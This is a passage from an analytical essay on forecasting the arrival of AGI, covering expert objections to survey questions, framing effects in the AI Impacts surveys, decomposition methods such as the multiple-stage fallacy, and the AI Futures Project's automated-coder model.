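Other experts rejected a fixed human standard for machines to reach. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer wrote that people continually create new professions, and that the whole range of professions will have changed by the time HLMI exists. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objected that the questions seemed to compare machines with people working without machines. He thought the questions "invite us not to think carefully". A fixed standard, such as LEAP's, meets both objections.

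Peter Gacs, a theoretical computer scientist, gave Kruel an objection to the comparison that is harder to answer. He wrote that people build machines to enhance and complement human abilities, not to compete with them directly, and that whenever machines take over a task, people will decide it was never worthy of humans. Without a direct contest, nobody will have to concede that the machines have won. Gacs thought history would not answer the question in the form people ask it. Even so, he estimated that jokes about the stupidity of machines would take at least 80 years to become outdated.

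Finally, some experts refuse to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-time critic of AI research, told Müller and Bostrom that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents thought the same, they picked 28 at random from the philosophers' conference and the most cited authors and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and their dates were not generally later than those of earlier respondents. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The check also can't include people who refuse to answer, as Dreyfus did, and the 25 who still didn't reply after a personal appeal are more likely than the other three to think the question pointless.

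Ford (2018) had more success in person. For *Architects of Intelligence*, he asked the researchers he interviewed for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. He reports that 18 gave a guess and five declined despite his best efforts to persuade them. Many told him that the path to AGI was highly uncertain and that nobody knew how many obstacles remained. According to the website of the book's publisher, Packt, the guesses ranged from 2029, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Most of the others who guessed would give a date only anonymously.

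### What research on expertise would predict

Psychologists have found that experts in many fields spend more effort than beginners on working out what kind of problem they have. In a 1981 study, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics PhD students and undergraduates to sort textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems that looked alike, putting those with springs in one pile and those with sloping planes in another. The PhD students grouped them by the physical principle involved, so a spring problem and a slope problem could go in the same pile if conservation of energy solved both.

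If AI researchers treat the AGI question similarly, they should notice distinctions that its wording hides, such as that between many narrow programs and a single program that can learn many jobs. Several comments on Müller and Bostrom's survey make this distinction.

But physics problems have known solutions, and the PhD students had solved many of them and found out whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice with the arrival of AGI. Forecasting it is more like what psychologists call *ill-structured problems*, for which people don't agree on the goal or on what would count as a solution. In the early 1980s James Voss and colleagues asked people to imagine they were in charge of Soviet agriculture and had to raise poor harvests. Specialists on the Soviet Union spent much of their time going over the problem's history and the political limits on any solution, and often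 recast it as a broader problem. Undergraduates mostly went straight to a list of causes and remedies, and so did chemists, who were experts in a different field.

The example of the chemists is a reason to be careful about who counts as an expert on AGI. When machines will do most human jobs depends partly on algorithms, but also on what those jobs involve now and will involve decades from now. AI researchers have special knowledge of only the first part. Bridget Cooper, another respondent in the PT-AI comments, doubted that machines would take over professions dominated by women, and thought that perhaps only men's jobs would be lost. Her claim is about the content of jobs, and skill at machine learning doesn't equip anyone to judge it.

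Both studies suggest that experts will work on the question before answering it, but neither gives a reason to think that their date will be accurate.

### Insight or self-protection

Most experts in these surveys and interviews give a number, so the contrast between laypeople who name a year and experts who ask what the question means is much weaker than the best comments make it look. In one batch of Kruel's interviews, eight people responded to the question about dates, and five gave all three years he asked for. Gacs gave a single figure. Michael Dyer, who studies how computers process language, declined to give percentages but said Kurzweil's forecast of before mid-century was at least 50 years too early. Only John Tromp, who studies algorithms and board games, gave no date, saying he would not make projections more than about 40 years ahead.

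The researchers who ran the 2016 expert survey gave respondents far more room to write than Müller and Bostrom had. Katja Grace says in AI Impacts' *Some survey results* that the data filled 344 columns, more than half of them for write-in answers. One question asked for the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI. AI Impacts reports that of the 74 people who answered, thirteen wrote that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, and only four wrote that people wrongly equate intelligence with something else. The question didn't ask about the survey's own definitions, so respondents who doubted those had less reason to say so there.

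The 2016 survey also gave people reasons not to dwell on definitions. Its introduction, in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, told researchers that many questions involved substantial uncertainties, asked them to "just give us your current best guesses", and estimated that the whole survey would take 12 minutes. Respondents also seem to have been unaware of how much their colleagues' answers differed. Their forecasts varied widely, but more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

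Surveys seldom give laypeople space to comment, so nobody knows how many would object to the question if they could. Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Questionnaire*, invited the general public to answer a version of their survey online. If that version kept the space for comments, the responses there would test the contrast between experts and laypeople much better than any comparison of dates.

It is also unclear what an expert's objection shows. The expert may have spotted a real fault in the question, but objecting is also safe, since someone who never names a year can't be wrong about it. Most of the researchers who gave Ford a date wanted to stay anonymous, which suggests that they saw some risk in having their names attached. Bengio wrote that people who had announced a date for superintelligence damaged their scientific credibility by doing so. He was criticizing the predictions, but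 his remark also implies that scientists can protect their credibility by not making one.

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described an incident that supports the less flattering reading. He had watched a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had talked about AGI. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, a test in which a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panelist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years. A breakthrough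 came within months, although the new results were still below 80%.

The panelists hesitated over the second question but not over AGI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if vagueness were what stopped experts from answering. Yudkowsky concluded that most confident talk about AGI being far away doesn't come from any model of how the field will progress, and that his question forced the panelists to look for one. This is one man's account of one panel, and he told it to argue that people should not wait for a clear sign of AGI before working on its risks. His question was also harder in one respect, because it asked for near-certainty about something that everyone in the room could check two years later. Yudkowsky credited most of the panelists with knowing their field well enough to realise how hard such forecasts are. Their silence may therefore have been good judgement, in which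 case they should have been just as hesitant about AGI.

One way to tell the two kinds of objection apart is to see whether the objector can say what would fix the question. The respondent who asked how finely to divide the professions had found two readings that could give very different dates, and choosing between them would remove the problem. Kruel's original interview question had a similar problem. It asked about AI "roughly as good as humans" at four subjects, which seemed to require a machine to match people evenly in all of them. A reader pointed this out, noting that some of the researchers had also objected, and Kruel agreed to change the question. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) gives the later version, which adds "(or better, perhaps unevenly)". The respondent who called the questions "kind of meaningless" because progress is non-linear was instead giving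 a reason why the date is hard to predict, and rewording the question would not make it easier.

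## How far does the wording move the date?

In the AI Impacts surveys, changing "task" to "occupation" moves the date by more than half a century. In the latest survey, one group of researchers gave 2042 as the 50% date for machines that can do every task (HLMI). Another group, asked about every occupation (full automation of labour), gave 2098. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should not be later.

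### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts can detect this because it assigns different versions of its questions to people at random. The groups that get each version should therefore hold much the same opinions, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by wording that should not matter. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so the gap can't be due to people skipping the one they disliked. The organisers had also tested the questions on people who said aloud what they thought each one meant.

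All four surveys found a gap between the two dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the dates in the 2016 survey were 45 and 122 years ahead. Grace and colleagues give the dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Portfolio gives those from December 2024.

| Survey | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 50% date for every occupation (full automation) | Gap in years | Years to full automation divided by years to HLMI |
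|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap in years has narrowed since 2022 because both forecast dates have moved closer, but the gap has grown proportionally. Researchers in 2016 put full automation less than three times as far away as HLMI, and by 2024 they put it about four times as far away.

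Whether the question asked about tasks or occupations made a difference of 69 years. By comparison, the HLMI date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

Adamczewski found that writers report the HLMI dates far more widely than those for full automation, so most people hear about only one of the two. He combined the two questions into a single estimate, partly to prevent selective quotation. This is fairer than quoting whichever date suits the argument, but if one group misunderstood its question, the combined estimate still contains part of the mistake.

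The method of calculation could also exaggerate the gap. The date for full automation lies well beyond 50 years, usually the longest period on the form, so for people who gave probabilities for set periods, AI Impacts has to extend its fitted curve past anything they said. But the curve didn't create the gap, which also appears in the simple medians that AI Impacts published for 2016. Among researchers who gave a year for a 50% chance, the median date was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for full automation. Among those who gave a probability for the next twenty years, the median was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

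### Why full automation cannot come later

The argument takes two lines, in which *t* is any year and P means probability:

> If HLMI exists by *t*, full automation exists by *t*.
>
> So P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The second line holds because an event is at least as likely as anything that guarantees it. Anyone who gives a 10% chance that machines will be able to do every task within twenty years should give at least a 10% chance that they will be able to do every job by then. The chance of full automation must therefore reach 50% no later than the chance of HLMI does.

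No researcher received both questions, so none contradicted themselves across the two. But if everyone's beliefs satisfied the inequality, the group averages would satisfy it too, apart from chance differences between the groups. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of decades in the same direction four times.

The first line is easier to dispute. AI Impacts wrote in 2016 that HLMI is "logically required" to come after full automation, whereas Grace and colleagues later called the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. A nurse's job includes deciding what to do next, but that is also a task, and the definition covers *every* task, so it doesn't explain how a machine could do all of a nurse's tasks and still be unable to do the job. Combining the tasks might also cost something, even if machines were cheaper at each one. That could plausibly explain a delay of some years,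 but hardly one of 69 years.

Other answers break the same rule. In 2016, the median date for automating the work of AI researchers was 50 years away, ten years later than the median for all tasks together. In 2023, respondents put the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away and all tasks together 24 years away, even though HLMI has to be able to solve such a problem. The three-year difference may be chance, because only about 250 people considered each individual task in that survey.

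### What respondents may have had in mind

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who expects a war or an economic collapse could then, without contradiction, give full automation a later date than HLMI.

The 2016 medians allow a rough check on this, because the questions have hardly changed since. If HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years in an undisrupted world, the overall chance of full automation must be at least 10% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. An overall chance of 0.01% would mean that the chance of no disruption was at most 0.1%. This figure is approximate because the two medians come from different people, but few researchers can have thought disruption that likely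 over the next twenty years.

Respondents may also have read "task" narrowly. In machine learning, the word usually means something like translating a sentence or labelling an image, so respondents could easily have overlooked work such as running a hospital. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stressed that the HLMI definition covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. The 2016 survey probably didn't prompt this narrow reading, because its list of specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came after the HLMI question.

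Grace and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation in which people thought of physical work when reading about occupations but not when reading about tasks. The answers to another question count against it. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). People who thought physical work was the main obstacle would surely have named more plumbers and electricians.

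A third possibility is that people answered the question about occupations as if it asked when machines will actually replace workers. Sarma and colleagues misread the definition this way, so some respondents probably did too. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2016, the people who answered about occupations put the automation of truck driving only 10 years away and that of retail sales 13.5 years away, which leaves little time for employers to replace everyone. Even a delay as long as the one with electricity would account for only about half of the 2023 gap.

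The order of the questions seems the most promising explanation. Before the question about full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that will be especially hard to automate. The HLMI group gets no such list, so its members may imagine AI that is much better than today's without checking whether it could do the hardest jobs they know of. This would explain why AI researchers gave their own jobs a later date than "every task", which the other explanations do not easily account for.

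Even if this is right, the later date isn't necessarily better. Thinking of hard cases can correct a careless answer, but it can also give one extreme example too much weight. In 2016 the median estimate was 100 years for the job among the last to be automated and 90 years for full automation, so many people may have roughly repeated the figure they had just given.

### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts also varies which number respondents fill in. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, they are given a probability, such as 50%, and write the number of years until the event is that likely. In the *fixed-years* version, they are given a number of years and write the probability that the event happens by then. Each person gets the same version throughout the survey.

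Both versions are about how the chance of HLMI rises over time. If half of all researchers think the chance will reach 50% within 40 years, then half must put the chance within 40 years at 50% or more, so the median answer to "How likely is HLMI within 40 years?" should be 50%. In 2016, the median answer was 40 years when researchers were asked when the chance would reach 50%, but only 30% when they were asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years. The comparison is possible because of a typing mistake on the form, which should have said 50 years, like the other questions in the survey.

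In 2023, people who filled in years put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions of the question equal weight and arrived at 2047. They say they do not know which version is more accurate.

The size of this effect depends on how you measure it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression on the 2016 answers that controlled for gender, seniority, citations and where people had studied. In that regression, asking for a year made the date roughly 30% nearer, with a p-value of 0.044, barely below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But the effect also appeared in later surveys and in earlier tests that AI Impacts ran on online workers.

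A likely reason is that asking for a year implies there is one. In the fixed-years version, people who doubt that machines will ever do everything can write a low probability each time. When asked for a year, they have to think of one far enough away, and they may find it odd to write 200 or 500 years. None of the surveys tests this explanation directly.

Both groups see the same definition of HLMI, so differences over its meaning can't explain the effect. The researchers observed framing effects in all the 2016 questions that asked for predictions, including quite concrete ones, such as when AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee.

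### Five percent or one in fifteen million

The most extreme example of this kind concerns human extinction, not the date of AGI. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on a long-run forecasting tournament. When members of the public gave the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

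The institute changed both the answer format and what people read before answering, though people usually attribute the result to asking for odds instead of percentages. Before answering in the "1 in X" form, people saw examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Someone who has just read that figure may choose a number of similar size for extinction, whatever form the answer takes. To separate the two causes, the institute would need to show the examples to some of the people who answer in percentages and withhold them from some of those who answer in odds.

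Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that the result undermines her own figures for extinction risk. She points out that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the subject gave figures similar to everyone else's or slightly higher. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and she adds that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

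Her first argument assumes that people start with a tiny probability and then round it. A respondent who thinks "unlikely, but possible" has no specific number to round, and 5% is a natural way to write that as a percentage. However, at least some AI researchers will write fractions of a percent without an example to prompt them, since the 2016 median for full automation within twenty years was 0.01%. The experiment was on the general public, so we don't know how researchers would respond to the lightning example.

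Question wording probably matters most for the earliest AGI dates. A researcher who gives a 3% chance of AGI by next year may mean little more than "probably not", and might say 1 in 10,000 on a different form. The dates by which researchers give AGI a 50% chance should be less affected, because it is much harder to confuse an even chance with one in a million.

Changes in wording can also have little effect. The 2023 survey used three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. One version was general, one specified that people had failed to control AI, and one set a limit of 100 years. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%. Researchers may have had stable opinions, or they may have given "5%" as a stock answer for a small risk.

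### An unclear question or an unconsidered answer

These results could mean that the question about AGI has no stable meaning, so people picture different events when they answer it. Alternatively, the question may be clear enough, but most people may not have worked out what they think before the survey, so they form an answer on the spot.

Asking for years produces different dates from asking for probabilities, more likely because respondents have no settled view than because the question is meaningless. Both groups read the same description, and the difference also appears for tasks such as folding laundry, where hardly anyone would say the question is meaningless. People without a settled view would be expected to answer this way, particularly on such a short survey.

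The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to interpret. It has persisted through four surveys and an expansion from two publication venues to six, and people clearly find it natural to read full automation as adoption. This is consistent with the two wordings bringing different events to mind, but also with "every task" bringing nothing definite to mind until someone mentions surgeons and truck drivers.

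Even if the two groups pictured different events, a pollster could solve that by specifying which one was meant. Inconsistent answers are poor evidence that a question has no answer. People who guess the length of the Danube in miles and later in kilometres may give figures that don't match, but the river still has a length. The surveys are better evidence that researchers haven't thought the question through than that it is not well formed.

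The simplest way to learn more would be to ask the same people both questions, in random order, and point out any conflict between their answers. If most of them said they had made a mistake and changed one of the dates, that would suggest they had not thought their answers through. It would also be useful to know which date they changed. If they kept both dates and explained that one was for feasibility and the other for adoption, the conflict would come from how they understood the words.

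In the 2016 survey, respondents answering consecutive questions gave a median of 100 years for one especially difficult job and 90 years for all jobs, even though all jobs include the difficult one. Unless a few skipped answers account for the difference, some respondents contradicted themselves. Different readings of the word "task" can't have caused this, because both questions were about occupations.

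AI Impacts could also swap the introductions, so that some people considered the list of jobs before answering about HLMI and others answered about full automation without it. If the dates depended on the list and not the definition, the definitions would matter much less than they seem to. Another test might need no new survey, because AI Impacts already asks people how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations were just as wide among those who had thought about this a great deal, lack of thought would be a much less convincing explanation for it.

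## How do forecasters break the question up, and does it help?

Forecasters often split a hard question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers, a method called *decomposition*. This makes them consider the hard cases and intermediate steps that many survey respondents seem to have skipped. There is some evidence that decomposition makes people more accurate, but it comes from questions about quantities researchers could look up and events a few months away. Nobody has shown that it makes forecasts of AGI's arrival date more accurate.

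### From an event to a probability

The first step is to define the event precisely. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but refuses to make judgement calls. A question passes his *clairvoyance test* if she could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" fails because she would have to ask where in the city and whether drizzle counts. It would pass if it asked instead whether the gauge at Lisbon airport will collect at least one millimetre of rain tomorrow.

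"Will machines surpass human intelligence by 2050?" fails the clairvoyance test badly, because the clairvoyant would have to ask many of the things that experts asked Müller and Bostrom, such as what counts as a profession. LEAP's question passes, since she could count the panelists' votes. But a question can pass the test and still be about the wrong thing, because someone who wants to know about machines may not care how a panel votes.

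Next, the forecaster looks for a *base rate*, which is how often similar things have happened. AGI has no obvious precedent, so people have to improvise. One crude method is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in *n* years of trying, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen in the next *m* years. Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, researchers have been trying for 70 years, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24/95, or 25%. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 24/39, or 62%. The rule also gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year, which is far too high for AGI. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, used a much lower first-year chance and estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A base rate for AGI therefore depends heavily on choices, such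 as the start date and the first-year chance, that the historical record doesn't settle.

The forecaster then splits the path to the event. One way is to list stages that must all happen, and to estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. For four stages A, B, C and D, where the bar means "given":

> P(all four) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

Forecasters can also feed measurable inputs, such as spending on computer chips, into a model that produces a date. In either case, the forecaster should compare the result with a direct guess. If the two are far apart, at least one is wrong, and looking for the mistake is often the most useful part of the exercise.

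### Four stages and 17 percent

Suppose the event is that by the end of 2040, a company sells a system that passes a fixed set of tests for 200 office occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecaster might decide that four things have to happen and give each a probability:

- AI companies can keep paying for much larger systems (0.8).
- AI takes over most programming at those companies (0.7).
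- The same methods work for the other office jobs (0.6).
- The cost falls below the limit (0.5).

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.168, or about 17%.

That answer is correct only if each figure after the first is conditional on the earlier stages. Multiplying figures that were estimated separately assumes that the stages are independent, which is unlikely here. If AI has taken over most programming, it has probably turned out to be easier to build than many people thought, and automated programming should help with the remaining stages. The forecaster might then raise the last three figures to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75, which would make the product 38%. Taken separately, the original four figures are compatible with any answer from 0% to 50%. The answer would be 50% if the first three stages always happened whenever the fourth did, and 0% if at least one stage always failed.

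The list may also leave out a route. A new method might produce such a system without AI companies first automating their own programming. If that has a 20% chance of working when the main route fails, it could add substantially to the total probability.

| Calculation | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Stages treated as independent: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 17% |
| Later stages likelier given earlier ones: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 38% |
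| Independent stages plus a second route: 0.168 + 0.832 × 0.2 | 33% |
| Both corrections: 0.384 + 0.616 × 0.2 | 51% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so a long enough list will make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 90% each come to only 35%. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and wrote that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove the figure was wrong, since a 2% event can happen. But the stages were clearly not independent, because a candidate who survives the first few votes has shown that he has supporters.

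A low product may still be too high, because the forecaster may have missed a stage as easily as a route. One more stage at 70% would cut the 38% to 27%. Splitting an event into alternatives, however, can push the answer up. In a 1994 paper, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. So a forecaster who lists many hurdles will tend to get a lower probability of AGI than one who lists many routes, even if they know the same facts.

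### Taking the AGI question apart

Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions about AI into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans ("if someone does this, it will work"), and claims about the field itself, such as an argument that AI is impossible. They also sort the methods behind predictions into causal models, trends without a causal model, comparisons with similar cases, philosophical arguments, and the authority of experts or non-experts.

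Armstrong and Sotala apply this scheme to the common argument that AI will arrive once computers can perform as many operations per second as the brain. The part about computers extends a trend that has held up well. The rest assumes that enough computing power is all AI needs, and people who make the argument often don't defend that assumption. Armstrong and Sotala call progress that comes from money and hard work *grind*, and progress that needs new ideas *insight*. They think people are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games often come out late, but their publishers' dates are rarely absurd. Insight is much harder to predict, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. The scheme shows which part of a prediction most needs support, but it doesn't produce a date.

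The economist Robin Hanson breaks the question up by field. Starting in about 2012, he asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. They know the work and lived through the period, so they don't have to predict anything. Most of the dozen or so who answered said 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. If progress continues at the same speed, a subfield that covered 10% of the distance in twenty years needs another 180 years to cover the rest, and one that covered 5% needs another 380.

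Hanson's method avoids asking researchers about fields they don't know, but it assumes progress stays steady. If a subfield covered the first 10% of the distance in 20 years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years at the same speed, but about 38 if the speed doubled every ten years from now on. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 67% of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 10% said the opposite. Their median career was six years, so they were comparing much shorter periods than Hanson's. His question also requires people to estimate the distance to something nobody has built. Someone who thinks language is mostly grammar will give a very different percentage from someone who thinks it requires understanding the world.

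### A model that dates the programmer first

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, first forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive. This is an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group then estimates how long it will take to get from there to AGI, which it defines as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

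The project's model originally relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. So in August 2026 they added two other ways to estimate when one will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which they trust most, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

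A simplified version of the uplift method has three inputs. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x at the time, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

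Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter. The alternatives below are all figures that the post mentions.

| Inputs | Months | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Remainder doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |

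Raising the final target from 20x to 32x adds only about four months to the forecast, so not knowing the exact figure hardly matters, but the estimate of present uplift matters a great deal. The 4x estimate comes from a survey of Anthropic's own employees, who may overrate the tools they make. The 1.04x estimate is the low end of a METR study that METR thinks was biased downward, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Guessing the date directly would have hidden this disagreement, which better measurements could narrow.

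Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The authors say they tried to choose inputs without looking at the results first, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. They also adjust the model's output, so the final forecasts are partly direct guesses. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he did with an earlier model whose date now looks too early. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%.

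The definition of the automated coder doesn't quite pass Howard's test either. The clairvoyant can see everything a company will do, but if the company never has to choose between its programmers and its AI, she would need to judge what the company would have chosen.

The group's dates have also changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, would arrive before 2029. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

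They changed their minds because of a report that month in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By the group's calculation, this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group had estimated that overall progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and a closely related measure of speed-up had been among the furthest behind.

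Since the forecast has separate inputs, outsiders can see which one moved it, but they can't check that input. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence from their report as proprietary. METR's own estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.3x to 3x. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that another of the model's inputs, time horizons, comes from tidy benchmark tasks and greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. By his account, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

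### When the parts and the whole disagree

A 2022 forecasting tournament allowed a rare comparison between a decomposed forecast and a direct one by the same kind of people. Some of its superforecasters estimated quantities in Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* model, which predicts when transformative AI will arrive based on when someone could afford the computing power to train it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, put these estimates into the model and kept Cotra's figures for how much computing power training would take. The model then gave about a 35% chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2070. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.8%.

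The two figures are for different events. Being able to afford the computing power doesn't guarantee that anyone will know how to use it, and the questionnaire defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak. Someone could therefore accept both figures by giving the remaining steps about a one in nine chance. There is no sign that the superforecasters held this specific view. They may have rejected Cotra's figures or not connected the two questions. The comparison still helps identify what to ask them.

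The structure of models like Cotra's makes their forecasts easy to update, but the forecasts are also sensitive to the models' inputs. Sarma and colleagues report that her original version gave a median of about 2050, and that people who have applied newer trend data to such models get dates around 2030.

### Does decomposition make people more accurate?

The most direct test of decomposition, which means breaking a question into parts, used quantities rather than dates. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong (no relation to Stuart Armstrong, who built the database of AI predictions) published it in 1994. To estimate how many cigarettes a country smokes in a year, for example, you can guess the total, or you can estimate the population, the share who smoke and the number each smoker smokes, then multiply them. MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition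 had improved accuracy on the nine problems where the true number was extremely large and people were very unsure of it, but not on the other six. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made the other estimates worse.

The pattern follows from how errors combine when estimates are multiplied. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four estimates, each typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about four. That is better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of ten, but worse than one that is off by a factor of three. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of sixteen, which is worse than either direct guess.

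The date of AGI is uncertain enough for decomposition to help. But the errors in the estimates for each part are probably not independent, because someone who thinks intelligence is easy to build will tend to give an early estimate for every part. People also disagree about which steps lead to AGI, while the experiments used problems with a known structure, such as calculating the number of cigarettes.

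For forecasts of real events, the best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in the IARPA forecasting tournament that produced the first superforecasters. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and covered ten principles, including looking for base rates, updating on new information and reviewing past mistakes. Welton Chang, Tetlock, Mellers and Eva Chen reported in 2016 that it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). An improvement of that size is about the difference between giving 55% and 57% to an event that then happens.

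This is a small but reliable gain for an hour's work. It is not clear how much of it came from decomposition. Splitting a question into parts was not one of the ten principles, though Tetlock recommends it elsewhere, and the researchers didn't test the principles separately. The questions were also mostly about politics and economics, and their answers were known within months.

The best participants kept some of their advantage over longer periods. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is still far shorter than the decades that many AGI forecasts cover.

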